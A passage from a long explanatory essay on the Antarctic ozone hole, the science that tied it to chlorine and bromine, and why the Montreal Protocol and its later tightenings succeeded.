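*d*[O₃]/*dt* = −2*k*[M][ClO]²

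where *k* is now the rate constant for forming the dimer and [M] is the density of the air. Doubling the ClO makes the loss four times as fast, so a loss that would have taken six weeks takes less than eleven days. If ClO rises a hundredfold, this cycle runs ten thousand times faster.

The square helps to explain why the hole appeared so suddenly. Chlorine in the stratosphere had probably doubled in about 15 years, and Hartmann and colleagues note that a doubling could not cut ozone by half if loss rose only in proportion. They also describe a possible threshold. When a molecule of hydrogen chloride reacts with one of chlorine nitrate, each of the two chlorine atoms released can capture a molecule of nitrogen dioxide, making two new molecules of chlorine nitrate. Each hydrogen chloride molecule therefore uses up two of nitrogen dioxide. If the air starts with 2 parts per billion of nitrogen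 oxides, 0.8 parts of hydrogen chloride use up 1.6 parts of them, and all the chlorine ends up in chlorine nitrate. With 1.2 parts of hydrogen chloride, the nitrogen oxides run out first and the remaining chlorine stays active. CFCs may have pushed hydrogen chloride past this threshold in the mid to late 1970s, although nobody had yet tested the idea in a full model of those years.

The ozone loss stops later in spring, when the clouds evaporate, the vortex breaks up, and outside air brings in nitrogen oxides that return the chlorine to its reservoirs.

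### The view from McMurdo, 1986

Susan Solomon, lead author of the 1986 paper, took a team to McMurdo, the American base on the Antarctic coast, that August. According to NOAA, the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, the team used balloons to record 33 vertical profiles of ozone between 25 August and 6 November. The profiles showed the loss developing during September. It was concentrated in the lower stratosphere, where the solar theory predicted the least change.

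Instruments on the ground measured other gases from the light and microwaves reaching them through the stratosphere. Nitrogen dioxide was very scarce, whereas the solar theory required it to be abundant. ClO reached about 1 part per billion in the lower stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride was scarce in early September, but the amount overhead had more than tripled by 24 October, as expected if chlorine was returning to its reservoirs.

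These results showed that the chemistry was badly disturbed, but they came from one site, and the altitude of the ClO could be measured only roughly from the ground. They also did not rule out air movements as a contributor. Total ozone over areas of several million square kilometres sometimes dropped by 25 to 50 Dobson units within a day or two and then recovered. Chemistry could not act that fast, so winds must have caused these changes.

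The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) announced some of the findings, published in *Nature*, on 10 September, six days before the treaty was signed in Montreal. By then the delegations had been negotiating for nine months.

### Flying into the hole, 1987

To settle the question, scientists needed to measure ozone and ClO in the same air. NASA's ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane that cruises at about 18 km, could do this. It was based at Punta Arenas in southern Chile, along with a DC-8 fitted out as a laboratory. Zurer, reporting for a chemistry magazine, counted 160 scientists, engineers and technicians in the town. Tuck (2017) recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that the ER-2 made its first flight south on 17 August.

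It flew 12 missions. On each one the pilot flew south to about 72° at an altitude of 18 km, dived to about 13 km, climbed again and flew home. *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic* reports that ClO usually rose from about 10 parts per trillion at 55° south to about 50 at 60° south, then jumped tenfold within a few degrees of latitude near 65°.

On 23 August, when the sun had been back for only a few days, the aircraft measured high levels of ClO inside the vortex, but ozone was much the same on both sides of the edge. On 16 September, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, ClO was high again and about two-thirds of the ozone inside the vortex had gone. The edge of the vortex was ragged that day, so the aircraft crossed several patches of disturbed air, and ozone fell each time ClO rose.

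The famous September chart would prove little without the one from August, because ClO and ozone both change at the edge of the vortex and could have moved in opposite directions without one affecting the other. The August flight showed that the ClO was present before the ozone disappeared. In *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989) found that over the whole series of flights, ozone loss grew from about 15% to 75% in the disturbed region, where ClO reached up to 500 times its normal level. At the aircraft's highest altitudes, the rate of loss also matched the rate calculated for the dimer cycle from the measured ClO.

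Measurements from the other instruments counted against the rival theories. Nitrogen compounds measured 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside the disturbed region and 8 to 12 outside, which again contradicted the solar theory. Air rising from below should have increased nitrous oxide and CFCs as the ozone fell, but they stayed about level through September. Temperature records were also evidence against rising air as the main cause. The Antarctic stratosphere had been getting colder in October and November but had changed little or not at all in August and September, so most of the cooling came after the ozone loss. In models, having less ozone to absorb sunlight made the stratosphere about 6 °C colder by the end of October.

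The meteorologists were still partly right, because without the cold, isolated polar vortex the chlorine would have stayed in its reservoir compounds.

The team announced its first results about two weeks after the signing. In a statement summarised in NASA's *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989), the scientists said that they would normally have taken months or years to disclose such findings, but that the public had good reason to be concerned. They called the results preliminary, and some problems remained. ClO dropped off sharply at lower altitudes where ozone was also disappearing, and chemists were unsure what sunlight turned the dimer into. If it broke back into two ClO molecules, the cycle would destroy no ozone.

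The scientists compared their full results at a meeting in Snowmass, Colorado, in May 1988. Physics Today's *Ozone depletion at the poles* then reported that the data left no doubt that CFCs were primarily responsible. *Free Radicals Within the Antarctic Vortex* (Anderson, Toohey and Brune, 1991) made a firmer comparison between the observed and predicted rates of ozone loss, using better laboratory measurements of reaction rates and better instrument calibration.

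### The Ozone Trends Panel

The hole was over Antarctica, where almost no one lives. The standard view in 1985 was that ozone was not declining over the populated north.

In 1986 Rowland and Neil Harris examined the world's longest ozone record, which observers at Arosa in the Swiss Alps had kept since 1931. Ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in late summer, and combining all the months can hide a change that affects only some of them. Rowland and Harris therefore analyzed each calendar month separately. Several autumn and winter months had significantly less ozone after 1970 than before. They also found winter losses at two American stations, in Maine and North Dakota, when they compared 1976–86 with 1965–75. Both periods are 11 years long, so the solar cycle affects them about equally.

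The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, extended this comparison to every suitable northern station. All 18 had less winter ozone in the later period. If each station had been equally likely to show a rise or a fall, the probability of 18 falls would have been about one in 260,000. Neighbouring stations share weather, so the true probability was higher, but chance was no longer a good explanation.

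In March 1988 the panel reported that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, and that the evidence strongly implicated chlorine in the Antarctic loss. In October 1987 average ozone at 80° south was 49% lower than in 1979, and at altitudes between 15 and 20 km more than 95% of the ozone present in August had disappeared.

Benedick (2005) called the conclusions "stunning" in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a Senate committee. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the hole nor the northern decline, so they were probably underestimating future losses. The findings also changed the target. The atmosphere naturally holds about 0.6 parts per billion of chlorine. By the late 1980s it held 3, and the hole had appeared when the total passed about 2. The treaty's 50% cut would not stop chlorine from rising, and even holding it steady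 would make the hole permanent.

The new target was demanding. To get from 3 parts per billion to 2, the human contribution had to fall from 2.4 to 1.4. By a rough calculation, if the gases last 50 to 100 years on average, that would take 27 to 54 years even if emissions stopped completely.

### DuPont decides to stop

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. Later that month, the panel reported and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had promised 13 years earlier to do so if research showed a significant threat.

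Dialogue Earth stresses the commercial motive and quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division, who said in 1988 that "there is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there." The treaty had created this motive by guaranteeing that customers would need substitutes. But DuPont had the same commercial interest at the beginning of March, when its chairman was still arguing against deeper cuts. The timing suggests that the panel's report changed DuPont's position, while the prospect of selling substitutes made the change affordable.

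### London and Copenhagen

The treaty already required a review in 1990. At the review meeting in London that June, governments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. The table gives the main cuts for industrial countries, measured from 1986 levels for CFCs and halons and from 1989 levels for the two solvents. Each cut applies from the start of the year shown, except the CFC cuts agreed in 1987, which applied from July.

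| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in the original treaty | 20% in 1993, 50% in 1998 | 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 | 75% in 1994, 100% in 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze in 1992 | 50% in 1995, 100% in 2000 | 100% in 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No control | 85% in 1995, 100% in 2000 | 85% in 1995, 100% in 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No control | 30% in 1995, 70% in 2000, 100% in 2005 | 50% in 1994, 100% in 1996 |

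Governments could tighten the CFC and halon cuts by vote, but they had to formally amend the treaty to add the two solvents. Developing countries kept their extra time to comply, and in London governments also agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change. In Copenhagen governments added HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes for CFCs, to be phased out by 2030.

Between the two meetings, in June 1991, the Philippine volcano Pinatubo erupted and filled the stratosphere with fine particles, on which reactions like those on polar clouds could take place. Hartmann and colleagues had warned that a large eruption might cause such reactions outside the polar regions. According to Rowland, NASA's satellite recorded a new seasonal low for global ozone every day for nearly 13 months from mid-April 1992. The Copenhagen delegates met about midway through this period.

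### How far the hole was a warning shot

A warning shot is a visible harm, short of catastrophe, that could prompt stronger rules. The ozone hole was a visible harm short of catastrophe, but historians and diplomats disagree about whether it prompted stronger rules, at least those of 1987.

Benedick has maintained that the negotiators kept the hole out of the bargaining. He told the Senate that they did so because most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have natural causes. He was present at the negotiations, and the records of the talks support him, including Watson's advice at Leesburg to set the Antarctic losses aside for the time being. He is less reliable on the hole's discovery, since he repeated in the same testimony the story that satellite computers automatically rejected the low readings.

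IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* takes the opposite view, that the discovery of the hole spurred governments to adopt the 1987 controls. The hole could still have influenced negotiators while it was off the agenda, since newspapers had been printing maps of it since November 1985. The treaty's terms also give this view some support. Models forecast only a small ozone loss under a freeze, which was a weak argument for cutting production in half, so something else must have made a freeze look inadequate.

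The ozone hole may be one reason governments agreed to the 50% cut, but there are other possible reasons. CFC production was growing again, Hoffman had shown that concentrations would keep rising under a freeze, and EPA faced a legal deadline unrelated to Antarctica. The hole probably made ministers and voters readier to accept a treaty, though nobody can say how much of the 50% cut it accounts for.

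The case that the ozone hole drove the later tightening is much stronger. Benedick himself wrote that governments "moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty" once scientists had proved the link with CFCs in March 1988. Only the Antarctic chemistry gave a reason to bring chlorine back down to 2 parts per billion, which required a phase-out. DuPont changed its position within weeks of the proof. For nearly three years, while the hole was unexplained, the company had gone no further than accepting limits on growth.

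Besides the hole, the ozone decline over the north and the existing treaty helped bring about tighter controls. The panel announced the northern decline together with the cause of the Antarctic loss, and Rowland credits the combination with changing the minds of CFC producers. A winter loss over Europe and North America might have led to deeper cuts even without the hole, though probably more slowly, since the models of the time would still have forecast small losses. Richard Smith, who led the American team in London, argued in The Foreign Service Journal that success came from the process the protocol set in motion rather than the agreement itself. When the proof arrived, governments already had a list of chemicals, a date for a review and a way to change the required cuts. If the hole's cause had become clear in 1984, before the Vienna Convention, they would have had to negotiate all of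 that first.

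## Explanations of why the treaty worked

Between March 1985 and November 1992, governments went from a convention that set no limits on CFCs to a firm date for ending their production in industrial countries. Political scientists and economists have explained this in several ways. Explanations that credit unusually favourable circumstances support the view that catastrophe was narrowly avoided, while those that credit the treaty's design suggest that the same designs could work elsewhere.

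### A community of experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas credited the treaty largely to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists in different countries who share an understanding of a problem and how to address it. Atmospheric scientists, EPA staff and UNEP officials agreed that chlorine was dangerous, and those inside government turned that view into policy.

The negotiations give this explanation some support. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson's judgment that the 50% cut came mainly from American officials, who took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition. These officials worked at the EPA and the State Department, where the scientists' case had the most support. Sunstein also stresses the large scientific assessments, including one from 1986 that concluded that continued growth in CFCs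 would cause large ozone losses. He lists the Ozone Trends Panel's report as also preparing the way for the treaty, but it came out six months after the signing, so it can only help explain the later tightening.

Governments with the same science drew opposite conclusions from it, which is a problem for Haas's explanation. In 1982, members of the American delegation said that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1985, European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Negotiations depended on expert agreement, since nobody can see ozone thinning, but that agreement does not explain why some governments acted and others waited.

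### Industry's motives

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) made DuPont's commercial interests central to their explanation, and the political scientist Robert Falkner later gave producers a leading role too. CFCs earned DuPont little, and a ban would create a market for more expensive replacements. European officials suspected at the time that American producers had already secretly developed substitutes.

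DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects that suspicion, finding that the evidence indicates DuPont did stop looking for substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, after governments had signed the Vienna Convention. In 1986 the industry's Alliance was still saying that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Two years later, companies including AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses in electronics and food packaging.

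Sunstein thinks progress on substitutes probably helped change the industry's position in 1986. DeSombre's dates make that unlikely, because the research had barely restarted by then. Fear of strict American rules that would bind only American companies explains the change better. DuPont said it wanted as many countries as possible in the agreement so that other manufacturers could not move production outside it, a reason that did not depend on having a new product to sell.

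Expected profits explain more of what happened after 1987, once the treaty had guaranteed a market for the more expensive substitutes. Taxes then narrowed the price gap. In 1990 the United States began to tax CFC-11 at $1.37 per pound and other chemicals in proportion to the ozone they could destroy. By 1995 the rate was $5.35, and many of the chemicals cost about three times what they would have without the tax. Halon producers lobbied successfully for an exemption. At the full 1990 rate, the tax on a halon with ten times the effect of CFC-11 would have been $13.70 per pound.

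The tax also encouraged smuggling. Converting an old car's air conditioner to a new refrigerant cost $200 to $800, and a garage that refilled it with illegal CFCs instead could make up to $2,000 on a canister. Up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market, according to industry estimates. DeSombre still thought the tax was worthwhile, because it sped up the switch to substitutes and the old cars would soon be gone.

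Imperial Chemical Industries, which had encouraged British resistance to controls, also came to see a commercial opportunity in substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a full phase-out. The treaty had given companies a commercial interest in its success. This depended on luck. The companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make the replacements, as Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

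### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein argues that the treaty worked because it was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. He relies on EPA estimates from the time, which Barrett had already used. Amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars, and the benefits are only those to Americans.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
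| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits were large because protecting the ozone layer prevents skin cancer and cataracts. EPA projected that, without controls, there would be more than five million American deaths from skin cancer and over 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. With a 50% cut in CFCs, it expected about 200,000 deaths and two million cataracts. The estimated value of benefits through 2165 depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future, and the analysts chose a low one. But even if the United States had acted alone, the costs would have exceeded the benefits only if EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of about 65.

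Sunstein concludes that the United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In his view, it therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would gain if everyone cooperated.

American self-interest can explain why the United States cut its own emissions, but those cuts alone would have done little for the ozone layer in the long run. As the bottom row of the table shows, if the United States had acted alone, the world would still have lost 49% of its ozone by 2100 instead of 50%, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing.

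National self-interest also does not explain Britain's position. British people faced a risk of skin cancer too, but their government opposed strong controls until after the treaty. Sunstein points to Britain's CFC exports and the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries, but this explanation concerns one company's interest more than the nation's. He adds that European governments may have misjudged their own costs and benefits. That is possible, but almost any decision fits a theory that governments follow their interests except when they misjudge them. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, goes further and objects to relying on cost-benefit analysis at all.

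Sunstein's global estimate builds on a 1997 Canadian study covering 1987 to 2060. The study estimated that the treaty would cost $235 billion and bring $459 billion in benefits to fisheries, farming and materials. Sunstein values the avoided cancers and cataracts at another $672 billion, for a net gain of about $900 billion. The study projected 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide. EPA had projected far more for the United States alone, but over a period more than a century longer. The treaty was therefore worth its cost even over the shorter period and without counting health benefits.

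### Cuts before the treaty bound anyone

If self-interest was enough, countries should have started cutting CFCs before the treaty required it. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this with emissions data from the late 1980s and found that the cuts were consistent with each country doing what suited it best, given what the others were doing. Richer countries had cut more, as the theory predicts if people want more ozone protection as they get richer. On this view, the treaty mostly formalized what governments would have done anyway.

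Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were a research institute's estimates rather than reports from the countries, and that these estimates overstated the cuts. The estimation method also seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with figures that countries had reported to UNEP, the pattern did not hold up. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had only the institute's figures to respond to. This reasonably defends their model of how governments made decisions, but it does not show that richer countries really cut more.

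The timing is another weakness. Emissions were still rising just before the treaty, and governments were already negotiating it or preparing to comply when emissions fell in the last years of the decade, so those cuts are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

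### A game of joining or staying out

Barrett's explanation deals with countries that had less to gain than the United States. A simple game with ten identical countries illustrates it. A country that joins the treaty pays 10 to replace its CFCs, and its cuts give every country, itself included, ozone protection worth 3. If all ten join, each gets 30 − 10 = 20, and if none joins, each gets nothing. But whatever the others do, a country that stays out saves 10 and gives up only 3, so it is 7 better off. No country therefore joins, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

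Now suppose that members refuse to trade in CFCs and CFC products with non-members, and that an outsider loses 2 for each member it can no longer trade with. If *k* other countries have joined, then

- staying out gives 3*k* − 2*k* = *k*
- joining gives 3(*k* + 1) − 10 = 3*k* − 7

| Other countries that have joined | Stay out | Join | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | Stay out |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | Stay out |
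| 3 | 3 | 2 | Stay out |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Join |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | Join |
| 9 | 9 | 20 | Join |

Joining the treaty benefits a country once four others have joined, and the benefit grows with each new member. But if every country expects the rest to stay out, they all stay out. Economists call this a coordination game, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, stress that creating such a game is the most that linking trade to a shared benefit can achieve. Trade limits can keep a large group of countries together but do not get the group started.

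The American figures help explain why countries joined. If four of the ten countries value their own cuts at 12 instead of 3, they will join whatever the others do, and their joining makes it worthwhile for the remaining six to join. The treaty's threshold for taking effect also helped, because it made early ratification less risky.

The game assumes that members would stop trading with outsiders, even though a trade ban usually hurts both sides. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they cut production but kept trading freely, CFC factories could move to non-member countries and undo the cuts. Governments dropped the idea of also banning trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts judged it not feasible. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade limits.

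That makes the explanation hard to test, because the record would look the same whether the threat worked or was unnecessary. The countries that stayed out are more informative. Of the developing countries that were major CFC users, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined by the time of the London negotiations. China and India could make their own CFCs, and DeSombre notes that producers outside the treaty could have formed their own trading bloc. In the game, a country with no trade to lose gets a payoff 7 higher by staying out, however many others join.

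### Paying poorer countries to join

Payments could persuade a country to join when it has no trade to lose. In the game, if nine countries have joined, the tenth's joining would bring them 3 each, or 27 in total. They could pay it 8, enough to make joining worthwhile, and still be 19 better off.

In London in 1990, rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the added costs that developing countries face when they give up the controlled chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Rich countries contribute according to the formula that sets their United Nations dues. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money. If it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the members and a majority within each group, so neither group can overrule the other.

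China joined the treaty soon after the London meeting, and India followed in 1992. In one forecast, the two countries would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The timing is good evidence that money mattered, though the threat of trade limits was also growing as more countries joined.

The Fund cost little compared with its benefits. DeSombre reports that by early 1999 it had received $847 million and approved nearly 3,000 projects, which were to end the use of 119,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by their effect on ozone. That is about $7 per kilogram of planned reduction, though only about a third of the reduction had been achieved by then. Barrett puts total contributions at $2.27 billion by July 2007. By EPA's estimates, other countries' cuts were worth about $2,200 billion to the United States alone, roughly a thousand times those contributions.

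Paying countries to close factories can reward them for building more. Developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs during their ten-year delay and expect the Fund to pay for replacing them later. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee stopped this kind of funding by ruling out support for plants built after August 1995 and requiring countries to show that their overall use of a chemical would fall.

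### The technical panels

Parson attributes much of the treaty's success to its technical panels, the expert groups that advised governments on replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Many of the panellists worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, and they kept finding that industry could replace them sooner and more cheaply than governments had assumed.

A chemical company knows more than any regulator about how fast it can change, and it has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The Alliance's gloomy 1986 forecast proved badly wrong within two years. On a panel, a company's engineers had to discuss the options with customers who would soon need a replacement and rivals who hoped to sell one, which probably made exaggeration harder. The panels also spread knowledge. DeSombre describes oil and gas specialists who served on halon panels, then changed how their own companies fought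 fires and eventually influenced the whole industry.

Expert advice also helped to close a loophole. The treaty allowed members to keep using a chemical for purposes they agreed were essential. From 1992, governments had to apply for these exemptions and have their applications evaluated, and the members rejected a number of them.

The change cost less than many people had predicted, and most industrial countries finished ahead of schedule. It is uncertain how much of this the panels achieved, because companies with a deadline, a tax and a guaranteed market would have looked for cheaper substitutes anyway. The panels more clearly helped by quickly telling governments what had become possible. Members could tighten the cuts by vote, so they could soon respond to good news about substitutes with stricter limits, which gave companies a larger market to invest for.

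### Whether others could copy the treaty

DeSombre calls the treaty remarkable but warns that its circumstances were particular. Scientists could settle the main uncertainties faster than is likely for comparable problems. The chemicals were mostly artificial and had a limited range of industrial uses. The countries most worried about ozone had also caused most of the damage, so they could begin by regulating their own companies.

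Barrett agrees that conditions were "unusually favourable" but thinks that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. He compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Kyoto's limits lasted only five years, did not apply to developing countries, and were not backed by restrictions on trade with non-members. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but it could refuse to take part in that period unless it was given a generous new limit. Governments adjusted or amended the Montreal Protocol seven times in its first eleven years, about as long as it took for Kyoto's first limits to take effect.

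Sunstein attributes the same contrast to cost, since influential studies suggested that the United States would pay a great deal under Kyoto and gain little. Comparing the two treaties cannot show which explanation is right, because Kyoto lacked both Montreal's favourable conditions and most of its design.

Sunstein's explanation gives other negotiators the least to copy. They cannot arrange for a leading power to gain 65 times what it spends. They also cannot choose who will be able to make the substitutes, though they can guarantee a market for those who do. They can partly influence expert agreement, since governments can pay for joint assessments, but they cannot ensure that scientific questions are resolved quickly.

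Other treaties could adopt the entry threshold, the power to tighten limits by vote, the technical panels and the Fund. Later environmental treaties have copied the idea of paying poorer countries' added costs. DeSombre doubts that this will stay affordable for larger problems such as climate change, and warns that countries may wait to be paid for steps they would otherwise have taken.

Trade limits are harder to transfer. They suited a short list of chemicals and the products that contained them, whereas almost all traded goods take some energy to make. Barrett therefore suggests dividing the climate problem into smaller agreements, including one modelled on Montreal for a few industrial gases. Governments did something close to this in 2016, when they added HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs were related chemicals from the same industry, and the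 panels and the Fund were already in place. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends applying the protocol's mix of rewards and penalties to cyber threats, although there is no short list of products to withhold from countries that stay out.

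## The argument that bromine would have been far worse, 1995 onward

The treaty could work only because governments still had most of an ozone layer to protect when they negotiated it. Crutzen argued that this was largely luck in his Nobel lecture of 8 December 1995, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*. A later version, *The Background of an Ozone Researcher*, has a section on how much worse things could have been.

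Crutzen wrote that if Farman's team had given up on its Halley measurements, the discovery might have come much later, governments would have felt less urgency, and a second ozone hole could have developed in the far north. He then imagined that the chemical industry had developed organic bromine compounds instead of CFCs, or that chlorine behaved chemically more like bromine. In either case, he argued, the world would have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s", probably before chemists had the knowledge to identify the problem or the instruments to measure it. He concluded that people had been extremely lucky, since nobody had worried about releasing either element before 1974.

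The first history depends on a choice that people could have made, and the second on a law of nature. Crutzen later used them separately, giving only the second in his short essay *Geology of mankind* (2002) and only the first, which he called "a close call", in the interview *Paul Crutzen*.

Journalists have preferred the scenario in which industry chose bromine. The New Republic's *What The Ozone Scare Can--and Can't--teach Us* describes a scenario in which companies used bromine-based fluorocarbons from the 1920s and destroyed much of the ozone layer before anyone understood why. The version that Mother Jones quotes adds that chlorine and bromine had seemed interchangeable. Crutzen did not say in his lecture how close industry came to choosing bromine. The retelling also credits DuPont with a choice that Midgley's team made at General Motors in 1928.

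### Why a bromine atom does more damage

Bromine destroys ozone in much the same way as chlorine. A bromine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone to form bromine monoxide (BrO), and a further reaction frees the bromine to start again. The two elements differ mainly in how long they spend in reservoir compounds, which do not attack ozone. Outside the polar regions, these compounds hold nearly all the chlorine in the lower stratosphere and only one or two per cent is chlorine monoxide (ClO), whereas about half of the bromine is BrO in daylight. This alone makes a bromine atom about 25 to 50 times as likely as a chlorine atom to be in a form that attacks ozone.

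Bromine's reservoirs are less effective than chlorine's because its bonds are weaker. Pulling a hydrogen atom off methane takes about 439 kilojoules per mole. Forming hydrogen chloride releases 431, so chlorine atoms react readily with methane. Forming hydrogen bromide releases only 366, so bromine atoms hardly react with methane and must react with scarcer molecules instead. Hydroxyl then breaks up hydrogen bromide more than ten times as fast as hydrogen chloride. Bromine nitrate, the other reservoir, lasts only minutes in sunlight, while chlorine nitrate lasts for hours.

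Bromine can destroy ozone without the polar stratospheric clouds that free chlorine from its inactive compounds. Crutzen pointed out that ordinary reactions between gases keep most bromine active, so it can do so at any sunlit latitude.

Bromine also speeds up the destruction by chlorine:

- BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂
- Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, so it works in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. The ClO dimer cycle works there too, but only in cold air with a great deal of ClO.

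### Equivalent chlorine and the factor α

To add the two elements together, scientists use

equivalent chlorine = Cl + *α*Br

where Cl and Br are the amounts of each element in the stratosphere, counted in atoms, and *α* is the number of chlorine atoms that would destroy as much ozone as one bromine atom. The current value is about 60 for middle latitudes and about 65 over the poles. Crutzen's lecture says "almost a hundred", citing a 1975 paper by Wofsy, McElroy and Yung, one of the earliest on the subject. The version in Mother Jones credits Crutzen with a figure of 45, which is the value that ozone assessments used in the early 2000s.

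In the 1990s, when both elements were near their peak, long-lived gases in the lower atmosphere held about 3.7 parts per billion of chlorine and 0.017 of bromine, or one bromine atom for every 220 chlorine atoms. With *α* at 60, the bromine is equivalent to 1.0 part per billion of chlorine, more than a fifth of the combined total of 4.7.

The Montreal Protocol's weights for halons are much lower, at 3 to 10, because they compare kilograms instead of atoms. A molecule of halon-1301 (CF₃Br) weighs slightly more than one of CFC-11 but carries one bromine atom instead of three chlorine atoms. If a bromine atom is 60 times as destructive as a chlorine atom, halon-1301 is about 18 times as destructive as CFC-11 per kilogram. Halon-1301 also releases its bromine more slowly in the stratosphere, which lowers the figure further.

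### How much earlier the damage would have come

Suppose that emissions grow by a fraction *r* each year and that damage depends only on emissions multiplied by potency. A chemical 60 times as potent then causes a given amount of damage when emissions are one-sixtieth as large, which happens earlier by

*t* = ln 60 / ln(1 + *r*)

At 10% a year, Rowland's estimate of growth in CFC demand from 1950 to 1975, this is 4.09/0.0953, or about 43 years. The table gives the result for other growth rates and for the three bromine potency figures in use.

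| Yearly growth in emissions | 45 times as potent | 60 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 129 years | 139 years | 156 years |
| 5% | 78 years | 84 years | 94 years |
| 10% | 40 years | 43 years | 48 years |

The result depends heavily on the growth rate and only slightly on the choice of potency. NASA Earth Observatory's *What Might Have Been* gives a growth rate of 3% just before regulation. At that rate, the formula puts the damage more than a century earlier, before CFCs were first made.

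Even the 43-year figure has this problem. The Antarctic loss began around 1976, and 43 years earlier was 1933, two years after the first commercial production of CFC-12. The formula assumes that emissions always grew at the same rate, but the industry started from nothing and grew much faster at first.

Amounts in the air give a better estimate. The ozone hole appeared when total chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, or 1.4 above the natural level. Since a bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, the equivalent amount of bromine is about 23 parts per trillion. According to Guan and colleagues, the air held less than 10 parts per trillion of CFCs in 1950. Most of those molecules carried two chlorine atoms, so the same number of molecules with bromine instead would have supplied up to about 20 parts per trillion. The air would have reached the threshold in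 the early 1950s, about 25 years earlier than it did.

In 1971, Lovelock found 40 to 70 parts per trillion of CFC-11 in the air. The same concentration of a version of that gas with three bromine atoms would have added 7 to 13 parts per billion of equivalent chlorine. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes a simulation of a world without the treaty that assumed 9 parts per billion of chlorine for 2030. If bromine compounds had sold as well as CFCs and lasted as long in the air, they could quite plausibly have caused worldwide ozone loss in the 1970s.

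### Most bromine compounds do not last as long

The weak bonds that make bromine so destructive in the stratosphere also make many of its compounds break up sooner, often in the lower atmosphere, where rain can wash the bromine out. With constant emissions *E* and an average lifetime *τ*, the amount of a gas in the air settles at *Eτ*. If emissions grow at a continuous rate *g*, the amount in the air is instead

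*B* = *E*/(*g* + 1/*τ*)

so a short lifetime matters less while an industry is growing quickly. The table applies both formulas to four bromine compounds that chemists could have made in place of CFC-12, assuming equal sales by number of molecules. It takes *α* as 60 and growth as 10% a year (*g* = 0.0953). The last three columns measure equivalent chlorine in the air.

| Compound | Boiling point | Lifetime in years | Relative to CFC-12, constant emissions | Relative to CFC-12, growing emissions | Years earlier |
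|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 (CF₂Cl₂) | −30 °C | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Halon-1301 (CF₃Br) | −58 °C | 70 | 21 | 29 | 35 |
| Halon-1211 (CF₂ClBr) | −4 °C | 16 | 5 | 20 | 32 |
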